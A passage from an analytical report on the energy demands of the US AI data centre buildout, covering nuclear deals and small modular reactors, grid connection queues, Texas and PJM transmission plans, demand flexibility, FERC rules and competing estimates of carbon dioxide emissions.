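| Susquehanna | Amazon | 1,900 MW | – |
| Clinton | Meta | 1,121 MW | – |
| Vistra reactors | Meta | 2,176 MW | 433 MW |
| Crane | Microsoft | – | 835 MW |
| Duane Arnold | Google | – | up to 615 MW |
| Constellation uprates | Google | – | 890 MW |
| Total | | 5,197 MW | up to 2,773 MW |

About 65% of the contracted capacity was running before buyers signed the contracts. Even if the Clinton plant would have closed without its contract, more than half of the total is existing power reassigned to new buyers.

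### Small modular reactors

Most of the remaining agreements are for small modular reactors (SMRs), which developers hope to build largely in factories and install in groups. No SMRs are operating commercially in the United States.

| Developer | Backer | Planned capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Power | Google | 50 MW, then 500 MW in total | 2030, then 2035 |
| TerraPower | Meta | Two 345 MW reactors, with rights to six more | From 2032, all by 2035 |
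| Oklo | Meta | 1,200 MW from 75 MW reactors | 2034 |
| X-energy | Amazon | 320 MW, later almost 1 GW | Construction by 2030, later units by 2039 |
| Elementl | Google | Three sites of 600 MW | 2035 |

These projects would supply about 6.6 GW by the mid-2030s if they all succeeded. Pendleton and Schuessler describe only one firm purchase contract, for the first 50 MW from Kairos, which is less than 1% of the total. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy that power and feed it into the grid that supplies Google's data centres. The other agreements are mostly modest investments, support for early development, or rights to buy power later, and the companies have disclosed few of the terms.

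Meta's plans alone would require eight TerraPower reactors and 16 Oklo reactors by 2035, but neither company has a commercial reactor running. Elementl had not chosen a reactor design by June 2026. A plant usually takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, so one begun in 2025 would open in 2035 if it took only 10. Google's target therefore leaves almost no room for the delays that are common with a first reactor of its kind.

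Pendleton and Schuessler estimate that all the nuclear deals announced by mid-2026, including those with existing reactors, total about 13 GW. That capacity would produce roughly 102 TWh a year, less than a fifth of forecast US data centre demand (Clean Power Press 2026, summarising their study).

If the SMRs are late, the data centres will still need power, and gas plants are the most likely substitute. Oklo's site is in Pike County, Ohio, where SoftBank's subsidiary plans 9.2 GW of gas generation. Once gas plants are running there, a late reactor will have to compete with their running costs. At the costs used earlier, new nuclear power would need a carbon price of at least $118 per tonne to displace an existing gas plant.

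### Why nuclear lock-in is weaker

Like a gas plant, a finished reactor is much cheaper to run than to replace. But a gas plant can sit idle as cheap backup because most of its running cost is fuel, while a reactor needs nearly the same staff, security and maintenance however much power it produces. NextEra's 615 MW Duane Arnold plant, for example, will support more than 450 jobs. A few years of low electricity prices can therefore close a reactor. Crane and Duane Arnold closed in roughly this way, because they weren't earning enough. A closure is hard to reverse once dismantling starts.

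Long contracts help, but buyers can get out of them. In 2018, Duane Arnold's main customer, the utility Alliant Energy, paid $110 million to leave its contract several years early, and NextEra scheduled the plant's closure. Google's 25-year contract could end the same way if its termination fee is small compared with what Google would save by leaving.

Some of the work done for the Palisades restart can be reused. In April 2024 the NRC (2024) issued an inspection programme for Palisades that inspectors could also use for any later restart. The environmental review at Palisades also became the starting point for those at Crane and Duane Arnold, according to PNNL (2026), the government laboratory that helped with all three. These are the increasing returns that Unruh described, and they strengthen the institutional side of low-carbon lock-in. These returns will run out quickly, though, because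 few plants are left to restart. The repair and licensing skills should carry over to uprates and licence extensions, but much less to building new reactors.

New reactors would create stronger lock-in, because factories, trained welders and fuel suppliers would depend on further orders. This would require buyers to keep ordering the same design, as France did. The technology companies have instead backed at least four designs, cooled by molten salt, gas or liquid metal. This insures against one design failing, but it splits 6.6 GW into orders that may be too small to lower anyone's costs. Pendleton and Schuessler conclude that the companies' interest has not yet produced the money needed for an order book. The federal government may do more for conventional reactors, with $17.5 billion in loans for utilities that order large ones, as Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reports.

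### Fuel, waste and a handful of buyers

The restarted reactors use ordinary nuclear fuel, which has established suppliers. TerraPower's design needs high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains more of the fissile isotope. For years only Russia sold it commercially, so a buyer that commits to these reactors also depends on a new enrichment industry. Oklo plans to use fuel recovered from spent reactor fuel, which would reuse some waste, but the process also recovers plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Pendleton and Schuessler include proliferation among the risks technology companies take on when they back nuclear projects.

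A reactor produces roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year per gigawatt of capacity. Running the three restarted plants for 20 years would add about 900 tonnes, around 1% of what American plants already store. The United States has no permanent disposal site, so the fuel will probably stay near the plants long after the contracts end. The technology companies mostly prefer buying power to owning reactors, so the plants' owners remain responsible for the waste and for eventual dismantling.

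*The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (Sarkar, 2025) expects communities to refuse new plants if they have to carry all the risks. Pendleton's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* points out that state regulators have no common way to judge fuel supply risks, storage obligations or the chance that a small modular reactor will be late.

The contracts also tie a large amount of nuclear capacity to four companies. Meta accounts for almost half of the contracted capacity in the table of existing, restarted and upgraded reactors, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for the rest. A slump in AI could lead all four to cut back at once. The federal government has lent or offered up to $2.9 billion for Crane and Duane Arnold, where Microsoft and Google are the main buyers. Without those buyers, the plants would sell at market prices again, which in 2019 and 2020 were too low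 to keep them open. Crane would have a better chance now because PJM pays plants much more for being available, but that price also depends heavily on data centres.

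## Grid connections and new transmission lines

Most data centres need a grid connection, including many that start out on their own gas turbines. In the busiest areas, the wait for a connection is now several times as long as the construction of the data centre. It is five to seven years in Northern Virginia, which has about 13% of the world's data centre capacity, and can exceed ten years in the United Kingdom. A new transmission line alone takes four to eight years (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Moving bits instead of watts*).

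### How a large customer gets connected

The procedure varies by region. PJM is a good example because it has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. The clearest account of its procedure is in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states.

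A developer first applies to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, giving the site, maximum power and date it wants. PJM itself has no connection queue for large customers (PJM, 2026).

Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload and whether voltages would stay within limits, even with a major line or power plant out of service. An AI data centre may also need a simulation of how the grid behaves over fractions of a second, because its load changes so fast. The utility does most of this work. PJM checks that the utility's plan would not harm the wider grid, which is much easier than checking whether it is the best plan.

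The study ends with a list of upgrades, which can range from a new transformer to a line across several counties. FERC wants engineers to consider quicker options first, such as installing better conductors on existing towers, which often takes one to three years.

A data centre's developer normally pays for the equipment that links the site to the grid. PJM also requires a customer who requests new transmission service to pay the full cost of any upgrades the request causes. But a data centre that buys its electricity from the local utility usually makes no such request. The utility adds the data centre to the load it already serves and puts the upgrades in its local plan, and everyone in its zone pays for them. Large-load tariffs can recover part of the cost from the data centre.

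Finally, the utility switches on the power, often in stages as the servers arrive. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, requires very large customers to send it live data and to let the grid operator disconnect them remotely. These customers also need permission to change their demand by more than 20 MW a minute. Under this limit, a 1 GW data centre would need 50 minutes to reach full power, and one whose load jumps by half within a second would need batteries to comply.

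FERC thinks a grid connection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. PJM's studies of new generators and transmission service take about two years, and it has proposed cutting this to one. If a data centre needs a new line, saving that year would shorten a wait of six to ten years to between five and nine. Where the existing lines are nearly adequate, the study takes up most of the wait, so a faster one would help much more.

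### Requests that may never become data centres

A developer who wants 1 GW as soon as possible has good reason to apply to several utilities and build wherever power arrives first. If five utilities all plan for the request, the region appears to need 5 GW. Duplicate requests slow down connection studies and can make a real project look as though it needs a new line when it doesn't. If a utility builds that line, its other customers may have to pay for it.

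Demand forecasts have been changing quickly. In a single year, ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, raised its forecast of the demand large customers will add by 2040 from 5 GW to 11 GW. In 2026 PJM started requiring utilities to ask large customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere. PJM now expects signed commitments for demand in the next few years and treats later projects as less certain. It has also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to independently assess data centre growth.

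Fees can also deter speculative requests. SPP charges a nonrefundable $10,000 fee plus study deposits of $100,000 to $300,000. These charges might stop a speculator from filing dozens of requests, but they are trivial for a company planning a gigawatt campus, which could easily hold a place in five queues. FERC suggests requirements that rise at each stage of the study, which should work better because keeping a spare place would become more expensive over time.

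### The Texas 765 kV plan

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, is planning its first 765-kilovolt (kV) lines. Its highest voltage until now has been 345 kV. For the same power, the higher voltage cuts the current by 55%. Losses rise with the square of the current, so a line with the same resistance would lose about 80% less energy.

The Texas legislature originally asked for a plan to supply the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, where producers want more electricity for their equipment. According to Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 2* (2026), ERCOT and the state's regulators went beyond that request and drew up a plan for the whole grid. By then ERCOT was forecasting a summer peak of more than 150 GW in 2030, about 50 GW of it from large customers (ERCOT, *Texas 765 kV STEP Eastern Backbone Project*, 2025). Google,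 which has data centres in North Texas, paid for a study that supported the 765 kV lines.

The whole plan would cost about $33 billion and include 2,468 miles of 765 kV line, according to Hoodline's *ERCOT Bosses OK $9 Billion Power Superhighway to Juice Texas Grid* (2025). ERCOT expects to spend about $5 billion a year for six years, so the lines would probably be complete in the early 2030s. The plan has three main parts:

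- Three lines that bring power into the Permian Basin. State regulators chose 765 kV for these in April 2025.
- A western loop that links substations within the region.
- An eastern backbone of 1,100 miles, from Northeast Texas to the Permian Basin. ERCOT's board approved this $9.4 billion project in December 2025.

Regulators must also approve each line's route. On 28 August 2026, Texas regulators approved two lines totalling 424 miles for nearly $3.95 billion, or about $9.3 million a mile, according to WBAP's *Texas Regulators Approve 424 Miles Of Power Lines Despite Calls To Wait* (2026). Landowners and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had asked for a pause. Three more lines were due for a vote in September.

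Texas shares the cost of transmission among all customers on the ERCOT grid, wherever the line is. Each pays according to its demand in the busiest quarter-hour of each month from June to September. On the same financing terms as the example gas plant, the $33 billion would cost about $2.9 billion a year. Spread over a peak of 150 GW, that is $19 per kilowatt, so a 1 GW data centre would pay $19 million a year. If the 50 GW of large customers never arrived, everyone else would pay $28.50 per kilowatt.

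Under this formula, a data centre that correctly predicts those four quarter-hours and switches to its own generators during them can avoid most of the charge, even though it uses the lines for the rest of the year. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, required regulators to review the formula.

### PJM's regional plan

PJM's board approved about $5 billion of regional transmission projects in December 2023 and $6.7 billion in February 2025. Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion Energy's Virginia zone, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission spending across PJM. That is about $1,200 for each kilowatt of new demand, or about half the recent cost of building a gas plant to supply that demand.

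The first batch includes a 67-mile, 500 kV line across northern Maryland, which PJM wanted by June 2027. Landowners have fought the developer's land surveys in court. The second batch includes a 765 kV line of about 260 miles from West Virginia to Maryland and another across central Virginia, both planned for around 2029.

For the largest lines that PJM needs for reliability, it splits the cost between its zones with a formula:

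zone's share = ½ × zone's share of PJM's peak demand + ½ × zone's share of the flow on the new line

Suppose a zone full of data centres has 15% of PJM's peak demand and accounts for 60% of the flow on a $1 billion line. It would pay the average of those two shares, 37.5% or $375 million, and customers in other zones would pay the remaining $625 million. For smaller regional lines PJM counts only the share of flow, so the same zone would pay $600 million of a $1 billion cost. Customers in a utility's own zone pay the full cost of its local projects.

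PJM recalculates each zone's share of a transmission line's cost every year. If a zone's data centres closed, its share would fall and customers in other zones would pay more for the same line.

### What a transmission line locks in

A gas plant commits its owner to one fuel, but a transmission line can carry power from wind, solar, nuclear or gas plants. The line's effect on emissions therefore depends on what connects to it and can change over its life. Its location is much harder to change, because towers can stand for more than half a century and later lines tend to follow the same route once a company has acquired the land.

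Between 2008 and 2014, Texas spent about $7 billion on lines to bring wind power from West Texas to its cities. Solar farms later used the same lines, although few people had expected much solar power there when the state planned the lines.

The new Texas lines could have a similar effect. Buchele (2026) reports in *Despite protest, regulators clear path for bigger transmission lines across Texas* that opponents of renewable energy were among those who fought the lines, and this effect may be why. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *An Economic Assessment of the 765-kV Strategic Transmission Expansion Plan* that 4 to 5 GW of new gas plants in West Texas, plus some shifting of generation elsewhere, could make the lines unnecessary. That alternative would tie the region to gas. If the new plants ran like the example plant, they would emit 7.6 to 9.5 Mt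 of carbon dioxide a year. The lines would bring in power from a grid that also burns a lot of gas, so they might reduce emissions only slightly at first. But imported power would get cleaner as Texas added wind and solar, while the gas plants would emit about the same amount per MWh.

PJM's West Virginia line is the less favourable case because it starts at the John Amos plant, one of the region's largest coal plants, and would probably carry a good deal of coal and gas power in its early years. It could help keep those plants profitable. After they closed, a reactor or solar farms could connect at the same substation.

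A strong grid also attracts more customers. Once several large lines reach Northern Virginia, the next data centre is easier to connect there than in a place with none, and its demand helps justify another line. Unruh described this network effect, which occurs whatever fuel generates the electricity. The risk is that the data centres leave or never arrive, because the lines can't be moved to serve them elsewhere.

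Qu and colleagues propose moving the computing instead. They modelled power grids, gas networks and fibre-optic cables in 149 countries and found that the cheapest places to build are mostly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. By sending work there over fibre, companies could bring more than 95% of the data centres facing connection delays online in 2030 and avoid 34 to 67 GW of new transmission capacity. These estimates assume a planner free to choose any site, but companies also have to consider data laws and physical security. The IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have already come under attack.

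### Data centres that cut their demand at peak hours

Engineers size a grid for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit into that capacity if the new customers reduced their use for a few hours.

The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand. It treated each area's highest past summer and winter peaks as the limits of what the system could supply. It then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as power the new customers would have to give up. It increased the new load until the power given up reached a set share of the new load's yearly electricity use.

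| Share of yearly electricity given up | New load that would fit | Hours a year with some reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

The reductions would usually be partial. Giving up 0.5% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 44 hours. Spread over 177 hours, the average cut would be about a quarter, and each episode would last about two hours.

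In a test in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while local electricity demand was high, mainly by slowing less urgent jobs. Google has since signed agreements with two utilities to reduce its machine learning work at peak times. These steps are encouraging, but a cluster of 256 chips uses only a few hundred kilowatts, and the operators of a gigawatt campus would have to make such cuts on demand for years.

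A data center developer should be happy to promise to cut its power use when the grid is strained in exchange for a faster connection. On the revenue estimate from Pandey and colleagues, giving up 0.5% of the year would cost a 1 GW site only $50 million to $60 million, about 1% of the revenue from opening six months earlier. Once the site is connected, the developer has much less reason to keep the promise. Each MWh of computing brings in more than $1,100 on the same estimate, so almost no electricity price would persuade the owner to switch off. Grid operators will therefore need contracts with penalties or the ability to disconnect the site themselves. Texas already requires new customers of 75 MW or more to cut their use in grid emergencies.

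Training is easier to interrupt than answering users' requests, because an operator can save the model's progress and pause. Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) point out in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* that demand from users peaks during business and social hours, when the grid is often busy too. They report that answering requests can account for up to 90% of the energy a model uses over its life. Batteries could cover some short reductions in grid power while the computers keep running normally, and the IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

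The Duke study also left out the limits of individual lines and substations. A region may have room for 10 GW while the substation next to a proposed site has room for none. Flexibility helps there only if the local limit is also reached in a small number of hours.

Even so, flexibility could avoid a lot of construction. Norris and colleagues found room for about 18 GW of new demand in PJM at 0.5% curtailment, equal to 60% of the data centre growth that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030. At recent prices, 18 GW of new combined-cycle plants would cost $43 billion to $47 billion. That saving is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that all the new demand is flexible and that old plants stay available. The data centres would also still use about 157 TWh a year, mostly from existing plants running for more hours, so flexibility would reduce gas use much less than it reduces construction.

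### Federal rules in late 2026

FERC controls the terms of transmission service between states, while the states control retail sales and decide where data centres and power lines can go. Most of Texas is largely outside FERC's control because its grid has few links to the rest of the country.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for customers above 20 MW. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators either to defend their existing rules or to propose better ones. It suggested that PJM treat any new site of at least 50 MW on the high-voltage grid as a large load, make upgrade costs clearer, and offer cheaper or faster service to customers willing to cut their use.

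The rules for co-location, putting a data centre on a power plant's side of its grid connection, are further along. Co-location can reduce the need for new lines, but it takes the plant's output away from other customers, and the data centre may still rely on the grid when the plant stops. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer three new kinds of service for these sites. SPP has created a fourth kind for large customers in general.

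| Service | What the customer gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Interim service (PJM) | Power before grid upgrades are finished | The operator can interrupt it until then |
| Firm contract demand (PJM) | A fixed amount with the same priority as other firm customers | It pays a penalty for drawing more |
| Non-firm contract demand (PJM) | A fixed amount when the grid has room | The operator can cut it when the grid is full |
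| Conditional service (SPP) | Power as available, for up to seven years | The operator can cut it until enough plants and lines are ready |

Suppose a 1 GW data centre next to a 1 GW reactor buys 300 MW of firm contract demand. It pays for that capacity whether or not it uses any, as JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains. If the reactor stops, the data centre can draw 300 MW from the grid and has to shut down the other 700 MW of load or supply it from batteries and generators.

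FERC also protected the grid's existing supply. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant can't withdraw its capacity from the grid to serve a neighbouring data centre until the upgrades needed to replace it are in service. The plant's owner must pay for those upgrades. This makes it slower and more expensive to reserve an existing reactor for one customer. New plants built for data centres don't face this obstacle because they take no existing supply from the grid.

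PJM has had less success with rules about who loses power first. It proposed that new large customers who hadn't brought matching new generation should have their power cut before others during shortages. FERC rejected most of this plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. For now, developers in PJM have less reason to bring their own plants, and more of the risk of a shortage falls on existing customers.

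Five grid operators had filed proposals by 19 November 2026. PJM's is the most ambitious. It would study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year process and ask for financial commitments earlier. PJM (2026) argues that this would weed out speculative projects and give states a clearer view of the costs that data centres cause. Some of its largest customers disagree. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), a policy director at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association predicts that the combined queue will delay both power plants and customers. The objection is plausible, because a long delay to one study could hold up everyone in the same round. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

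## How much carbon dioxide the buildout adds

Published estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from AI and data centres range from about 20 million tonnes (Mt) to about 600 Mt a year. The lowest covers the AI data centres that researchers could identify in 2024. The highest assumes that developers build every gas plant they have proposed for American data centres and run nearly all of them at full capacity. The whole US power sector emitted 1,485 Mt in 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026).

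### Counting AI data centres one by one

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Xie, Bistline and colleagues compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide from company pages, government and utility records and news reports. Operators rarely disclose whether a site runs AI, and only 181 of 451 candidates had clear public evidence of AI hardware or an AI-specific design.

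To find the others, the researchers trained a decision-tree model on the confirmed sites. It learned which physical features tend to go with AI, such as high power per rack, liquid cooling and large total capacity. Borderline sites count in part. The researchers reran the classification 5,000 times with random noise, and a site that came out as AI in 3,000 of those runs would get a weight of 0.6. They then estimated each site's yearly electricity use:

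electricity = 8,760 hours × power × completion factor × ramp-up × load factor × PUE

The completion factor discounts projects that are still at an early stage. The ramp-up term reflects the gradual arrival of servers, so a site that takes three years to fill uses a third of its eventual load in the first year. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total energy use divided by what the computers use, and it applies only where the power figure leaves out cooling and other equipment. Emissions follow from where the electricity comes from:

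emissions = weight × electricity × [(1 − b) × grid intensity + b × on-site intensity]

Here b is the share of electricity from on-site generation, and intensity means emissions per MWh. Suppose developers plan a campus with 1 GW of computers, a completion factor of 60%, a load factor of 70% and a PUE of 1.2. Once full, the campus counts as 4.4 TWh of electricity use a year. On a grid that emits 0.30 tonnes per MWh, that produces 1.3 Mt of carbon dioxide a year. If on-site turbines emitting 0.55 tonnes per MWh supply half the electricity (b = 0.5), the total is 1.9 Mt.

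Total emissions across all the sites rise from 20.4 Mt in 2024 to 68.7 Mt in 2030 under current policies. They grow more slowly than electricity use, which rises from 57 TWh to about 250 TWh, because grids get cleaner. In two scenarios with the same data centres but grids that get cleaner faster, the 2030 total is 53.6 Mt if countries meet their climate pledges and 48.3 Mt, still 2.4 times the 2024 level, if every grid follows a path to net zero by 2050.

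The United States accounts for 50.1 Mt of the 68.7 Mt. Texas alone accounts for 16 Mt, more than any country other than the United States. Emissions per unit of electricity also vary widely between countries. AI data centres in the United Kingdom use 8.1 TWh in 2030 and emit 0.7 Mt, while those in China use about twice as much electricity and emit ten times as much carbon dioxide.

On-site generation would supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres in 2030, and about nine-tenths of that would come from gas. AI data centres in Texas would emit about 17 Mt of carbon dioxide in 2030 if the state's grid stayed as it is. The cleaner grid that Xie and colleagues expect would cut this to 10 Mt, but on-site gas would raise it again to 16 Mt. In the net-zero scenario, on-site power in the United States adds about 17 Mt compared with running the same sites from the grid, which is more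 than AI data centres in all other countries emit together.

### How far to trust the 68.7 Mt

Xie and colleagues estimate 60.8 to 73.9 Mt for 2030. This range is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty about how many sites open and how hard they run, but not about which sites run AI or how fast grids get cleaner. Four campuses also make up about a fifth of the 2030 capacity, so cancelling one would noticeably change the total.

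The estimate for on-site gas looks low. It assumes a 20% share, or about 35 TWh a year. By mid-2026, developers had built or started building about 19 GW of on-site gas plants, which would generate about 83 TWh a year at a 50% capacity factor. Some of these plants will serve ordinary data centres or open late, but probably not most.

Xie and colleagues' count for China also looks low. *From Gigabytes to Gigatons* (2026) puts the emissions of all Chinese data centres at 96.3 Mt a year. The AI sites that Xie and colleagues found there emitted about 2.7 Mt in 2024, or roughly 3% of that. Worldwide, the AI sites they counted used about 14% of data centre electricity. Either China runs much of its AI in mixed facilities, or its operators publish less about their AI sites.

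Other researchers get higher totals for AI because their methods don't require locating the data centers. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, estimates AI systems' emissions at 32.6 to 79.7 Mt in 2025. Xie and colleagues describe such estimates as inferences from proxies such as server shipments, which don't show where the servers are. If Xie and colleagues' total grew by 50% in 2025, as electricity use at AI-focused sites did, it would reach about 31 Mt, just below de Vries-Gao's range.

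### All data centres

Most data centre emissions still come from sites that are not used exclusively for AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that emissions from all data centres will double to around 350 Mt by 2035, about 2% of the global power sector's total.

*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, by the insurance group Allianz, puts emissions at 286 Mt for 2025, which it says is 57% more than the IEA's estimates suggest. About 66 Mt of this comes from making hardware and constructing buildings, which the IEA leaves out. Allianz also warns of 643 Mt in 2030 if grids get no cleaner. But the IEA's projected 950 TWh for 2030 would produce only about 430 Mt at Allianz's 2025 emissions per MWh, so Allianz must be assuming much more electricity use, much more hardware or both.

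### Every proposed gas plant

The largest estimates come from adding up proposed plants. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026), a Bloomberg analysis, covers 99 planned on-site plants totalling 126 GW. At a capacity factor of 60%, these would emit 318 Mt a year, about a fifth of current US power emissions. At full power all year, they would emit about 530 Mt. The reporters say developers are unlikely to build all 99.

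*The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the American watchdog group Environmental Integrity Project, counts 74 plants with 143 GW of capacity and emissions of 662 million US short tons (about 600 Mt) a year. For plants that had applied for an air permit, it mostly uses the permit's emissions, which assume the plant runs as much as the permit allows. For the 43 without an application, it assumes that the plant never stops and, unless the developer has said otherwise, that it uses simple-cycle turbines. On that basis, the 9.2 GW plant in Pike County, Ohio, would emit 48 Mt a year, whereas a combined-cycle plant of the same size at a 60% capacity factor would emit about 19 Mt.

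The two analyses agree much more closely than it appears from their headlines. Both imply about 0.48 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. If the plants that Bird and colleagues counted ran at 60% of capacity, they would emit 360 Mt, and the remaining gap from 318 Mt is due only to the larger capacity on their list.

Bird and colleagues' 600 Mt is still twelve times the 50 Mt that Xie and colleagues expect from American AI data centres in 2030. Capacity accounts for about a fourfold difference, because Bird and colleagues include 143 GW of plants and Xie and colleagues include 35 GW of AI data centres. Bird and colleagues also assume the plants run all year, while Xie and colleagues assume about 57% of capacity, which multiplies the gap by 1.7. The higher emissions per MWh of on-site gas multiply it by 1.7 again. The lower figure is much more realistic for 2030 because so few of the proposed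 plants are under construction.

The 662 million tons is not a finding by Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees, although Nelder (2026), in *Data Center Emissions*, put it beneath a chart from their study in the journal *npj Climate Action*. The Alpines studied how AI helps oil and gas companies produce more. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* reports their estimate as 470 to 1,800 Mt a year, from an economic simulation with different levels of AI adoption. Nelder also gives the 662 million tons as 45% of US power emissions, but this compares short tons with metric tonnes, and the correct share is about 40%.

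If the Alpines are right, this effect is several times larger than everything data centres emit. But another study in the same journal estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 Mt a year by 2035, according to Scotten (2026) in *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*. Both numbers depend on how people use AI, and neither belongs in a total of the power plants' emissions.

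| Estimate | Coverage | Assumed use | Allows for cancelled projects? | Mt a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | Identified AI data centres, world | Estimated load | Already built | 20 |
| Xie and colleagues, 2030 | Identified AI data centres, world | Estimated load | Yes | 48–69 |
| De Vries-Gao, 2025 | AI systems, world | Estimated load | Already built | 33–80 |
| Allianz, 2025 | All data centres, with hardware and construction | Estimated load | Already built | 286 |
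| IEA, 2035 | All data centres, world | Projected load | Yes | about 350 |
| Day and Chediak, no date | 99 proposed on-site gas plants, US | 60% to 100% | No | 318–530 |
| Bird and colleagues, no date | 74 proposed on-site gas plants, US | Permit limit or 100% | No | about 600 |

### Gross and net emissions

The table's figures are gross, so they leave out what would have happened without the data centre or the plant. The net effect of an on-site turbine that emits 0.48 tonnes per MWh depends on the alternative. If the data centre would have taken grid power from an existing gas plant at about 0.36 tonnes, the turbine adds about 0.12. If the power would have come from a coal plant at about 0.92 tonnes, the turbine reduces emissions. But developers mostly build their own plants because a grid connection would take years. If the alternative during those years is no data centre, the full 0.48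 tonnes is additional. If it is a data centre elsewhere, the addition is 0.48 tonnes minus what that data centre would have emitted.

Estimates for grid power can instead be too low, because Xie and colleagues multiply a site's electricity use by its grid's average emissions per MWh, while new demand usually draws on whichever plants can produce more. They expect AI data centres in Louisiana to use 18 TWh in 2030 and emit 4.9 Mt of carbon dioxide, or 0.27 tonnes per MWh. If all 18 TWh came from the combined-cycle plants that Entergy is building for Meta, at 0.36 tonnes per MWh, emissions would be 6.5 Mt, about a third higher.

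### What the 189 GW pipeline would commit

Gas plants run for decades, so lifetime emissions are a better measure of lock-in than a yearly figure. The rule of thumb of 1 Gt (1,000 Mt) of carbon dioxide for every 12 GW gives about 16 Gt for the 189 GW that Global Energy Monitor counted for American data centres. If only 20% to 25% of that capacity is completed, as Cleanview's founder expects, the total falls to between 3 and 4 Gt.

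The committed emissions formula allows a closer estimate, using the 0.48 tonnes per MWh implied by both analyses of on-site plants.

| Built | Capacity factor | Years | Committed emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 189 GW | 60% | 30 | 14.3 Gt |
| 38–47 GW | 60% | 30 | 2.9–3.6 Gt |
| 38–47 GW | 50% | 30 | 2.4–3.0 Gt |
| 38–47 GW | 50% for 10 years, then 13% | 30 | 1.2–1.5 Gt |

The 50% rows allow for the spare capacity that on-site plants need. In the last row, the data centres get grid connections after ten years and keep their turbines as backup, which halves the total. Whether they get those connections affects the total about as much as whether developers complete 20% or 40% of the pipeline.

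Three gigatonnes is about two years of emissions from the US power sector. Spread over 30 years, it would raise the sector's annual emissions roughly 7% above the 2025 level, much less than the headlines about proposed plants suggest. The 189 GW leaves out the gas plants that utilities build for data centres and the coal plants they keep open, which would add further emissions. Entergy's ten plants for Meta alone total 7.5 GW and would emit about 430 Mt over their lifetimes, at the earlier example plant's rate of 57 Mt per GW.

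### What happened to US emissions in 2025

The measured increase so far is small compared with these projections. US power sector emissions rose 4%, or 58 Mt, in 2025, which Storrow (2026), in *Coal is booming. Here’s what it means for climate pollution*, calls the third-largest annual increase in 20 years. According to Bittle, power emissions had fallen by about a third since their peak around 2005.

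Besides the rebound in coal, the EIA blames a 119 TWh rise in electricity generation, caused by a hot summer and new demand from data centres and factories.

| Source | Change in generation | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 TWh | +78 Mt |
| Gas | −64 TWh | −23 Mt |
| Solar | +75 TWh | none |
| Wind | +12 TWh | none |

Roughly 60% of the increase, about 36 Mt, came from replacing 64 TWh of gas power with coal power after gas prices rose. Coal and gas together generated only 21 TWh more than in 2024.

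Data centres account for some of the rest. If their electricity use in the United States grew by 35 TWh, half of the worldwide increase, fossil generation would have fallen by about 14 TWh without that growth instead of rising by 21 TWh. Generating those 35 TWh would emit 13 Mt if it all came from gas plants and 32 Mt if it all came from coal plants, or between a fifth and just over half of the increase in emissions. The high end is unlikely because it assumes that none of the added coal power met other new demand.

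Xie and colleagues' current-policies scenario relies on the American grid getting substantially cleaner by 2030, but the grid's emissions per MWh rose slightly in 2025. One year is weak evidence of a trend, especially with gas prices forecast to fall in 2027.

### Does AI demand pull in clean power?

Besides their nuclear deals, technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power under long-term contracts, according to the IEA (2025). Inside Climate News notes that Microsoft reported matching all its 2025 electricity use with renewable energy. But Chevron is building a gas plant in West Texas for a Microsoft data centre. That plant and the Amazon-backed GW Ranch could together emit up to 45 Mt a year, according to Day and Chediak. Microsoft and Amazon say their climate goals haven't changed, and Amazon is looking into solar power and batteries for its site.

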